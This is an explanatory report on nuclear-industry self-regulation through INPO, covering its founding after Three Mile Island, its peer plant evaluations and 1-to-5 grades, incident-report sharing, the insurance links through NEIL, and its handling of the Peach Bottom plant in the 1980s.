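# Industry self-regulation that held up: nuclear power's INPO and other successes

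## Self-regulation, Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In industry self-regulation, the firms in an industry jointly set rules for their own conduct and check that members follow them. One of the best-known examples is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body in Atlanta that American nuclear utilities founded in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. INPO has no legal power over its members, but it sends teams to inspect their plants, grades the findings and presses the weaker plants to improve.

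### Terms, and a test

Government regulation rests on statute. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and can fine an operator or shut it down without its consent. A supervised self-regulatory organisation falls between government regulation and pure self-regulation. An industry body writes and enforces the rules, but the law makes them binding on members and a government agency oversees the body. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. A utility could legally leave INPO and keep its reactor licence, whereas a broker that resigned from FINRA could not go on selling shares to the public.

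Because firms are free to leave, some may become free riders, which benefit from an industry's good conduct without bearing their share of the cost. Suppose ten companies spend heavily on safety and the public comes to trust the industry. An eleventh that spends nothing enjoys the same trust, so each of the ten has a reason to cut back and let the others pay. A firm can free-ride by staying out of the scheme or, less visibly, by joining and then ignoring the rules. A voluntary body therefore has to persuade firms to join and then get them to do something expensive. With a dangerous technology, a free rider may also destroy the trust it benefits from, since one accident can discredit all eleven companies.

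Many industry codes are rarely enforced. In this report, self-regulation "held up" if firms stayed in, the industry body enforced its standards against its own members, outcomes improved or stayed good, and the arrangement lasted more than a decade. The decade matters because almost any industry will behave well for a year or two after a scandal. Outcomes are the hardest criterion to judge because they can improve for reasons unrelated to the industry body, so a scheme could pass this test without having contributed much to the improvement.

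### The accident

On 28 March 1979 Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, began to lose the water that cooled its core. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's own history, traces the damage to a pressure relief valve that stuck open and let coolant escape. The reactor had shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat after the chain reaction stopped, and only water was carrying that heat away. The operators did not realise they were losing water, because a lamp on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and another instrument suggested that the system held too much water. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators cut it back to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

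The accident released very little radioactivity. Of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped, and two decades of health studies found no rise in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. It did much more harm to public confidence than to public health. For some days the NRC's chairman worried that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. Government and industry experts contradicted one another, and about 144,000 people left the area. Afterwards, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed building new reactors than supported it.

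The NRC proposed a small fine for the operator, Metropolitan Edison, of $155,000, the legal maximum according to *Time* magazine's *Energy* (1979). The commercial damage was much greater. In the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident. Three Mile Island probably does not account for all of them. Utilities had placed their last orders for new reactors in 1978, before the accident, and the NRC went on to grant full-power licences to more than 40 reactors during the 1980s, most of them with construction permits from the mid-1970s. But the accident destroyed a reactor, halted licensing for a time and led to many new federal rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

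Walker and Wellock note that malfunctions like those at Three Mile Island had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had analyzed the information or passed it on. This discovery is directly relevant to what the utilities did next.

### What the Kemeny Commission asked for

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported at the end of October 1979. The commission attributed the accident only partly to the operators' mistakes. It found that Metropolitan Edison's training for control-room staff had met the NRC's requirements, but that those requirements were "shallow" and did not prepare anyone for an accident of this kind. It also criticized the NRC's handling of the emergency, calling the agency's actions "ill-defined".

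The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* said that the nuclear industry must "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". It called for a new regulatory agency to set strict standards, but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". The industry therefore also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence", covering management, quality assurance and operating procedures and checked by independent evaluations. The report also called for a systematic way to collect operating experience from every plant and send it quickly to the others, and for a separate safety group in each company that reported to high-level management.

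The commissioners suggested that the "recently created" INPO, or some similar organisation, might be suitable to run the programme. INPO is usually described as a response to the Commission's recommendations, including on its own *our history* page, but the utilities had announced it in June, four months before the Commission reported. They knew a presidential inquiry was under way and may well have wanted something to show the commissioners.

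### How the utilities founded INPO

The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, took the first step in April, within weeks of the accident, by initiating an oversight committee of eight senior utility executives. The details come from *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk that Selby, the head of Consumers Power Company in Michigan, gave that autumn. A second committee, at the Atomic Industrial Forum, recommended a permanent institute for plant operations. The oversight committee then appointed a steering group under William Lee of Duke Power and Jack Pfister of the Salt River Project in Arizona to develop the institute.

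Four industry associations made the plan public on 28 June. An internal NRC memo, Mattson (1979), *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, records that the institute still had no site or director in August. Its organisers reckoned that they had to convince 250 utility chief executives, far more than the number of companies running reactors, and planned to do so at regional meetings by early September. INPO formally came into existence in December, about nine months after the accident, and Lee chaired it until 1982, according to UNC Charlotte's *Biography of William States Lee III*.

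The executives fairly clearly feared for the industry's future. Selby said at the time that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". Lee was more self-critical when he briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners in March 1980, in a session recorded in the agency's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He told them that the industry had equated safety with compliance and had learned that this was wrong. He added that utilities now understood their "interdependence", meaning that each company's prospects depended on how the others ran their plants.

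The industry's later histories tend to leave out a further worry, about how the government would regulate after the accident. The utilities' own analysts had identified roughly two dozen factors behind it, and Selby complained of a tendency to require changes to all of them by regulation, when some of the remedies would conflict with others. He considered the regulatory process "subordinate in its effect on real safety" to the companies' efforts. A sceptic could reasonably read INPO as partly an attempt to limit government involvement. But Mattson, who led the NRC's task force on the lessons of the accident, had told the organisers in July that the agency generally supported an independent institute, and the August meeting made him more enthusiastic.

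The founders also considered free riders. Selby and Mattson reported that utilities would probably have to take part in INPO to qualify for a new mutual insurance plan covering the costs of future accidents. Selby described membership as voluntary, but with "sufficient incentive".

The board considered 107 candidates for INPO's first president and chose Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine. His instructions were to aim for excellence, and Lee told the NRC that INPO preferred the term "benchmarks of excellence" to the U.S. President's term, standards. The wording distinguished INPO's job, which was to try to raise every plant some way above the minimum that the NRC would enforce.

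### Governance, money and programmes, then and now

INPO's formal structure has changed little. Member utilities pay dues according to how many plant sites and reactors they have, and a board consisting mostly of their chief executives approves the dues, elects INPO's president and oversees the work. An advisory council of outsiders meets periodically, but it can only advise. The same was true in 1980, when its members included a physician, a former NASA safety director and two people who had sat on the Kemeny Commission. The companies that INPO inspects therefore both fund and govern it. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding", though nothing in the formal structure compels them to.

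The figures below come from the 1980 briefing, INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), and the chapter INPO wrote in January 2025 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

| | March 1980 | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | – | 27 | 22 |
| Annual budget | $11 million | $81.6 million | about $110 million |
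| Permanent staff | 25 | about 300 | about 305 |
| Staff on loan | 11 | about 60 | about 70 |
| Visiting peers on short assignments | – | more than 600 (in 2006) | about 650 (estimate) |

Nearly all of the growth came early. Pate, INPO's president at the time, wrote in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that the institute already had more than 400 specialists by 1986. That is more than it employs today. Consumer prices rose by about half between 2007 and 2025, so the budget has shrunk somewhat in real terms. The last row of the table shows that members lend INPO more people for short visits each year than it has on staff, and those people go home having seen how someone else runs a reactor.

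INPO's work began as four programmes, and Pate gives some figures from their early years. The core programme was evaluation, in which teams that included staff from other utilities regularly inspected plants. The second, training and accreditation, most directly addressed the Commission's complaint about operators. Utilities had committed themselves to submit 610 training programmes for approval by the end of 1986, and INPO had accredited 190 by that June. The third programme collected reports of equipment failures and mishaps and circulated the lessons, which nobody had done before Three Mile Island. The fourth, assistance, sent experts to plants that asked for help, and did so 102 times in 1985. A separate programme on emergency preparedness ran until late 1984, when INPO decided that it would learn more by watching plants carry out their emergency drills.

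All four continue under newer names, and INPO now also monitors plant data continuously between visits. An accrediting board still rules on each utility's training programmes every six years, in panels of five with three members from outside the nuclear utilities.

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has stayed a member throughout, INPO writes in the NRC's national report. INPO has therefore passed the first part of the test for more than four decades, though the next few years may be harder. Dozens of new firms now want to build reactors, many of them technology start-ups with no experience of running one. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others,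 Aalo Atomics, thought it "too early" to commit while the NRC's rules for very small reactors remained unsettled. This may only be caution from firms that have yet to generate any electricity, but free riding would begin the same way. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to win full admission, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

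The main independent study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another's conduct. Rees set out to explain how a body with no legal authority changed the way an industry behaved. He attributed the change largely to shared professional norms and peer pressure, which he called "communitarian regulation". The book is a qualitative case study that draws heavily on industry documents and interviews with people in the industry, with an appendix of safety indicators. INPO is hard to study because its reports on individual plants are confidential and members may not pass them on, so outsiders learn about its work mostly from participants. Rees got participants to talk, which few others have managed, but many of them had helped to build the system and had reason to think well of it. His account also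 stops in the early 1990s, and much of the published record since then comes from INPO itself.

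## Inspection by peers and the sharing of incident reports

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants secret, but it has described in some detail how it inspects them and how it warns the rest of the industry when something goes wrong at one plant.

### A plant evaluation from start to finish

*Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), gives the most useful outside description of INPO, which the commission studied as a possible model for offshore drilling. At that time INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every 24 months. Evaluations had once been more frequent. Pate gave the interval as about 15 months in 1986, when INPO had completed 231 evaluations, and Congress's audit office, the GAO, put it at about 17 months in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

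A team usually had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the company being inspected. According to INPO's 2007 report, however, the host company also supplied some peers. Inspectors took part in four or five evaluations a year, so they could compare many plants, and the visiting peers knew the job from doing it. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, estimated that about 13,000 experts had contributed over the years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

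The whole exercise took five or six weeks. For the first two, the team studied data that the plant had sent in advance. It then spent two weeks on site, where specialists divided up operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training. INPO has since added fire protection, emergency preparedness and industrial safety. Other members of the team look at matters that cut across departments, such as how the plant schedules work, tracks changes to its equipment and learns from its mistakes. The team leader concentrates on the managers.

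In every evaluation, inspectors also watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments under pressure. Real emergencies are rare, so a simulator is almost the only place where an outsider can see whether a crew would make the same mistake. When the timing allows, inspectors also watch start-ups, shutdowns, refuelling and emergency drills.

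The team then has to turn many observations into a few findings. Suppose one inspector sees a mechanic skip a step in a procedure, another finds an overdue repair, and a third hears a supervisor dismiss a problem. Each may be trivial, but together they might suggest that managers tolerate low standards, and the team would report that as the problem. Small groups spend a further week drafting the report, and the team may spend another going through it with INPO's president. The report lists the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement".

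INPO presents the results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. The team leader discusses the plant's safety culture, meaning how far its managers and staff put safety first, and often passes on impressions that the team cannot fully document. INPO calls these comments subjective and intuitive, and offers them so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. Government inspectors would find it much harder to share such impressions, because they have to show that a plant has broken a rule.

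The plant replies in writing, committing to specific corrective action on each area for improvement, and INPO includes the reply in the final report. The next evaluation team checks whether the action worked. In the meantime, INPO follows the weaker plants more closely and arranges help from other stations. It also counts how many problems recur from one evaluation to the next. The 2007 report describes this figure as improving steadily since 2005 but does not give it.

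### Standards above the legal minimum

Inspectors judge a plant against INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which now cover 15 areas of the plant's work. Each objective broadly states how a well-run plant should perform, and the criteria under it give the details. INPO writes them with help from its members, though Wallace notes that "INPO decides". INPO makes no allowance for a company's circumstances, so if a labour agreement conflicts with an objective, the company has to resolve the conflict itself.

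Plants choose how to meet the objectives. In a guideline that accompanied the 2005 edition, INPO expected utilities to carry out the intent of its advice but accepted that their methods might differ. The oil spill commission found that INPO strongly discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

Nuclear fuel is one area where INPO's standards are stricter than the law. Reactor fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, and a tube that cracks lets some radioactive material into the cooling water. In 2007 a small percentage of American reactors were running with one or more leaking tubes. The leaks were well within the NRC's legal limits. But in 2005 the utilities had set themselves a goal of no leaks, and these reactors fell short of INPO's standards.

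INPO aimed this high partly because its founders had seen at Three Mile Island that compliance did not guarantee safety. The NRC already inspected plants for compliance, so a second set of inspectors doing the same would have added little. INPO's objectives, which it admits are difficult to achieve consistently, also give the best plants something to work on.

The drawback is that excellence has no fixed definition, so a company cannot prove that it is excellent in the way it can show that it has obeyed a rule. The verdict depends heavily on who is judging. This would be a serious defect in a legal regulator, whose decisions have to stand up in court. INPO can work this way only as long as its members accept its judgement.

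### The grade from 1 to 5

The overall grade began in 1983, at INPO's annual workshop for chief executives. INPO gave each executive a set of indicators showing how far their stations took part in its programmes. One was an assessment of the station's overall performance, based on the evaluations and the judgement of INPO's team managers and senior staff. With the board's approval, INPO then began making such an assessment after every evaluation and sharing it privately with the chief executive at the exit meeting. INPO says it later added a numerical scale because utility managers wanted to know more precisely where their plants stood.

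INPO grades plants from 1, which means excellent, to 5, which means that the margin of safety is substantially reduced. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown. No plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO describes plants graded 1 or 2 as self-critical, with strong leaders and exceptionally reliable equipment. At plants graded 3 or 4, managers may not set high standards, equipment problems may be widespread and staff may lack basic knowledge in several areas. The grade affects a plant's insurance premiums and its chief executive's standing among other chief executives.

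The commission also reports that in about 2010 roughly 40 per cent of plants had a grade of 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4.

### Lighter visits for strong plants

The method has changed considerably since then, mainly because INPO no longer depends on visits for its information. Under a monitoring programme set up in 2014, plants send INPO operating data every month. Each monitoring leader follows about six stations and summarises INPO's view for their managers twice a quarter. INPO also calculates an overall performance index for plants, partly with neural networks. With this much data, it could reasonably ask whether a well-run plant needed a visit from a large team every two years, and its members were keen to reduce the burden.

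*New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes an early experiment at the Minnesota plant. The full team spent only one week there, then returned to Atlanta for a week to review its material and start writing. A smaller group then went back to check the findings with the plant before INPO settled them.

In 2021 INPO adopted a more flexible system, described in its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's national report. It now alternates two kinds of visit, about two years apart. One is a full peer review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, usually with 18 to 25 inspectors. The other is a "continuum site visit", with a basic team of four: the INPO employee who monitors the station, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the exit meeting and one "host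 peer" from the industry. INPO adds people if the plant's performance gives cause for concern. Even the smallest visit includes an assessment of operating crews in simulated emergencies and ends with a grade from 1 to 5 and a meeting with the chief executive.

At this rate a strong plant sees a full team only about once in four years. The risk is that a plant can keep producing good figures for some time after its managers have become complacent. INPO has tried to allow for this by assessing "sustainability", or whether the plant has the habits that would keep it good, separately from performance. INPO's managers also forecast where each area of the plant's work is heading over the next six months. INPO has not published evidence on how accurate these forecasts are.

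The system was still in place in January 2025, when INPO wrote the chapter. INPO's main changes in 2024 were to upgrade its computer systems so that members could see performance information in nearly real time, and to issue two new standards, on staff proficiency and on resilience to outside threats such as extreme weather.

### How a warning reaches other plants

The most damaging failure to pass on a lesson before the Three Mile Island accident followed a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox built the reactors at both plants.

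The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes the sequence. A false signal closed a valve and cut off the water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out. The valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The operator shut the reactor down by hand, but coolant was escaping, and within six minutes the water in the system had reached its boiling point. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, rose to its maximum, which made the system look full while it was losing water. About 25 minutes later the operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed another valve to block the leak.

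Eighteen months later much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, but there the operators took more than two hours to block the leak. The Kemeny Commission found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the company had not told its customers. One of the company's senior engineers had warned, 13 months before the accident, that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning "fell between the cracks", and the commission believed that acting on it could have prevented the accident. After the accident, the information spread quickly. The NRC sent plants a first bulletin on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident began, and on 5 April its *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six failures, including the relief valve.

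INPO's reporting system is meant to spread such warnings before an accident happens. When something goes wrong, the plant enters a record in a database that all members share. For the most urgent reports, it has to file a first version within six working days of discovering the problem, and for the next most urgent, within about 30 days. For ordinary events, it has 90 days to file a complete report. As of 2007, American plants were submitting more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per station, typically less than 50 days after the event.

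INPO's analysts screen every report for how significant the event was and whether it could happen elsewhere. They send out the important ones at four levels. Level 1 and Level 2 reports contain recommendations that members have to act on. Level 3 reports notify the industry of an important event and Level 4 reports describe a trend, but neither makes recommendations. The analysts also look for patterns that no one could see from a single plant's reports. For instance, unplanned shutdowns (scrams) rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO traced the equipment failures largely to a few systems, including feedwater, turbine generators and main transformers.

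Plants have a strong reason to act on the mandatory reports because inspectors check during plant evaluations whether the plant has carried out the recommendations and whether they have worked. In one example from INPO, a team checking a plant's response to an earlier report found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically. As early as 1986, INPO added in-depth reviews of how 11 plants used other plants' experience.

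There is some evidence that INPO's system has been faster than the government's. In June 1989 a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place, and the plant lost part of its outside power supply. INPO sent a report in September. The NRC's staff decided only in December that the industry needed a warning, and dropped their own notice when they found that INPO had already issued one. GAO counted about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC held back a notice for this reason; the NRC issued about 90 notices a year. But GAO was investigating duplication, and did not count the cases in which the NRC was first or INPO missed the problem.

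Under today's rules, Davis-Besse would have had to report its stuck valve within weeks, and a search of the database would probably have turned up similar cases. INPO could then have required every plant of that design to teach its crews that the reactor can be short of water even when the pressurizer is full, and its inspectors could have tested the crews in a simulator. But someone at INPO would still have had to recognize that this report, out of thousands, mattered, even though the incident had ended without a disaster. Even that might not have been enough, because an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox did recognize the problem and it did not help.

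### Where peer inspection can fail

Managers know when the inspectors are coming, because the plant sends data beforehand and INPO schedules its visits around those of the NRC and other inspectors. They therefore have time to tidy up and put off awkward jobs. INPO partly gets around this by sending observers ahead of the main visit, during refuelling or at other times when staff are especially busy. The monthly data probably help more, since a plant has to supply them whether or not a visit is due. Surprise inspections would fit badly with INPO's approach, because its teams rely on staff talking to them openly.

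The inspectors also have reasons to be lenient. A visiting peer knows that a similar team will soon be at their own plant, perhaps with someone from this one on it. INPO doesn't let peers judge their own company, and its own managers have the main say in the grade. It pays its permanent staff about as much as the industry would, so that it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. But a third of a full team is on long loan from utilities and another third is visiting peers, so most of the team will go back to work for a utility.

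Even so, the little outside evidence available does not suggest that INPO was lenient with its members. In 1993 Public Citizen, a watchdog group, compared some of INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones. INPO's inspectors had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Two years earlier, NRC staff had told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that the NRC's own inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, already knew about any significant problems. Both accounts may be right, since the NRC's inspectors could have known of problems that never appeared in a public report. Wallace also recalls that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, which they would have had little reason to do if its inspections were lenient. A review by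 senior executives ended up giving INPO more authority, he recalls.

Grade inflation is harder to rule out. When 80 to 90 per cent of plants receive one of the top two grades, it could mean that the plants are very good or that the graders are generous. INPO says its standards keep rising. In 2007 it reported that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant while the standards became much tougher, so a 2 would have been harder to earn than in the 1980s. By 2025 it reported that the number of plants with low grades had fallen substantially. Both claims are plausible, since the plants' measured performance also improved over the period, but nobody outside the industry can check them without seeing the grades and the reports behind them.

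INPO depends most on candour. The plants write their own incident reports, and inspectors learn much of what they know from conversations with staff. To encourage honesty, INPO keeps its reports confidential and expects members not to use them for commercial advantage or in lawsuits. It can also check a plant's reports against other sources. The law requires plants to report significant events to the NRC, so a company would struggle to hide a serious one from INPO. Near misses and minor faults are much easier to leave out, and Davis-Besse's stuck valve in 1977 shows how important those can be.

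Candour also helps little when a plant's managers have stopped looking for problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant, found that leaking boric acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's evaluations of American plants, which had been running for about two decades, had not prevented this. INPO attributed the damage partly to the plant's poor safety culture. In one of its mandatory reports, it told every company to review the case with its managers and investigate any unexplained signs of trouble at its own plants. Evaluation teams then checked each station's response, and in 2003 INPO began separate inspections for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

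## Sanctions without legal power: grades, chief executives and insurance

INPO cannot fine a company or close its plant, and it cannot easily shame a company in public because it keeps its reports secret. Its main sanction is to tell more and more people about a plant's problems, starting with the company's chief executive and ending, in serious cases, with the NRC.

### From the exit meeting to the boardroom

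INPO tells the chief executive about a poor grade privately, at the exit meeting, and then returns to the station sooner. In the 1980s, it followed a poor grade by bringing forward the next full evaluation and sending a small team for a "progress check" in between. It now sorts stations into four categories by how closely it watches them. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the least-watched category, and that INPO wanted 90 per cent there by 2030.

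The other chief executives learn a plant's grade at INPO's annual conference, usually in November. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the practice as it was in about 2010. INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a room with nobody else present and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Those with weak plants typically described what they were doing to improve them, and other companies sometimes offered to lend staff. At dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants graded 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

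Shame is presumably part of why the closed session works, although the commission wrote that it was not meant to shame anyone. The people in the room run reactors themselves and can recognise a poor excuse. They would also bear some of the cost of an accident. NRC chairmen speak at the same conference, as Burns did in *Regulatory Perspective* (2016), but only chief executives attend the session on grades.

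If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can take what Wallace calls "formal follow-up action", which can reach the company's board and end in a change of executives. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, testified that in its first 15 years INPO had persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had resolved particular safety problems. Neither Wallace nor World Nuclear News, which reported the testimony, identifies the plants, so it is hard to know how much persuading the companies needed.

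Neither account lists probation, suspension or expulsion among INPO's tools, and INPO has evidently never expelled a member, since every licensed operator still belongs. If it did expel one, it would lose access to the plant that worried it most. It can go to the NRC instead. According to the oil spill commission, INPO met the agency four times a year to discuss general trends, and notified it of serious problems at specific plants. INPO has good reason to report such problems sparingly, because it depends on candour from plant staff.

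### The insurer

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to the plant, decontamination of the site and losses from interrupted power production. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, governs claims from the public.

The oil spill commission found that sites with top INPO grades paid lower premiums, and Wallace adds that the grade also affects coverage. Neither says how large the difference is, but one policy gives some idea of the possible scale. The South Texas Project, a two-reactor station, paid $4,785,000 for the year from April 2014 under Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL)'s *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014). If a top grade had halved that premium, the station would have saved about $2.4 million a year, which is useful to a plant manager but small compared with the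 cost of an idle reactor. The policy also provided for a further charge of up to ten times the premium, or $47.85 million, so members have reason to care how well NEIL judges the others.

Losing the insurance altogether would be much more serious. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, or to notify it promptly if they leave and show how they will replace INPO's oversight. As of 2011 nobody had tried to leave, and the commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from anyone who did. A reactor owner could not easily go elsewhere. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of onsite property insurance at each reactor site, and according to an NRC background paper, NEIL is the only company that provides it. So although a utility can legally leave INPO, it might then lose the insurance it needs to comply with the NRC's rules, which is roughly what the founders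 had planned in 1979.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. The tools Trout lists include pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring its behaviour and making cover conditional on safe practice. NEIL can use all of them fairly cheaply because INPO has already inspected the plants. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning fits NEIL well.

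NEIL's access to INPO's evaluations seems to have varied. According to the commission, NEIL's staff could view the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but could not take copies. But in 1984 NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report on the company's reactors. The company agreed that November, just before its Peach Bottom plant began to receive very bad reports.

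### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which had two working reactors, is one of the few cases in which outsiders can follow INPO's sanctions step by step. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent the board of the company that ran the plant a 12-page letter recounting the case, with 17 attachments. Pate was building a case against the company's management, but many of the attachments are letters and notes written at the time of the events.

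INPO evaluated Peach Bottom in December 1984 and found that performance was declining. It told the chief executive, Lee Everett, and the chief operating officer, John Austin, that the problems included weak corporate support for the plant. INPO returned early, in December 1985. Pate then wrote to Everett that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Of the 44 other plants that INPO had evaluated since its previous visit, only three had done as badly.

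The exit meeting went poorly. Company managers challenged the handful of findings they could dispute, and these took up much of the discussion. Pate wrote again six days later. He argued that even if the company was right about a fifth of the 431 deficiencies the inspectors had recorded, Peach Bottom would still look worse than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response and that he fully accepted the need for improvement.

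In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom made an error with the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. INPO had warned the whole industry about such errors more than two years earlier. An INPO employee who looked into what had happened to the warning found that the plant's training coordinator had put INPO's later report on the subject on the operators' required reading list, and the operations engineer had taken it off. Pate went to Philadelphia in April to see Everett and Austin privately. That month a progress-check team learned that a technical adviser had kicked the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, making his legs buckle, and that the supervisors had not reprimanded the adviser.

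The grade of 5 did not trigger a shutdown, contrary to the oil spill commission's account of the grades. INPO raised the plant's grade to 4 in November 1986, citing some improvement, and the plant was still operating the following March.

### Who told the NRC

Accounts differ on what led to the plant's shutdown. According to the commission, INPO's inspectors had reported employees sleeping on the job, and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown. INPO's letter supports neither claim. It lists in detail the warnings given before the shutdown, which cover lax supervision, horseplay and unauthorised reading but not sleeping.

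The letter attributes the discovery to six engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told company management what they were seeing and, when that did not help, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) is consistent with this account. The NRC's regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* also reported that the NRC had acted on a tip, and that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months.

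INPO therefore does not seem to have brought about the shutdown, except perhaps indirectly. Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that INPO had reported Peach Bottom to the NRC beforehand. When a trade newsletter asked in September 1987 whether INPO had shared information with the agency, its spokeswoman declined to comment and said that INPO preferred to deal with troubled plants directly. The NRC had reached a similar view of the plant on its own. An NRC briefing paper lists three fines in 1983 and 1984 and a critical assessment in June 1986, and the agency's chairman had met Everett privately that November.

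### The letter to the board

In April 1987 Everett asked INPO for help, and it assembled a panel of four executives from other utilities and one of its own staff. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and its operators, who would have to undergo psychological assessment and sign a new code of conduct.

Pate thought this was wrong. In August he told a committee of the board that operators were much the same everywhere and that these had behaved badly because of the climate their managers had created. He said the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but any improvements were unlikely to last. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the company in public that its management problems were as serious as its operators' mistakes, and that he was nowhere near ready to let it restart. The same month INPO's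 inspectors graded the plant 5 again. At the exit meeting Everett asked them, in effect, why they were telling him all this when he had just reorganised the company.

In December Austin at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from the company's internal investigation. INPO had no legal right to them, but Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know, and Austin eventually gave way. One of the interviews described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

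In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while apparently nobody at headquarters had. INPO also asked Everett to pass the letter to NEIL, the utilities that co-owned Peach Bottom and the heads of the NRC. The company forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and wrote in a covering note that the letter raised no new substantive issues.

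Austin resigned five days later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. In March Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced a new president and said that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April. The oil spill commission calls this a "firing", but Everett was to remain on the board as chairman of its executive committee. His successor, Joseph Paquette, soon accepted that the shutdown order had been necessary, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million that August and allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

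### Did peer pressure work on its own?

At Peach Bottom, INPO warned the company's two most senior executives for more than two years, but the operators kept sleeping on duty. The NRC's fines, criticism and private meeting had not worked either. The shutdown changed the company's position. It cost the company about $5 million a month in replacement electricity and between $250 million and $300 million in all, according to press reports collected by Three Mile Island Alert. Pate's chronology records no action by NEIL, although NEIL should have been receiving INPO's reports throughout.

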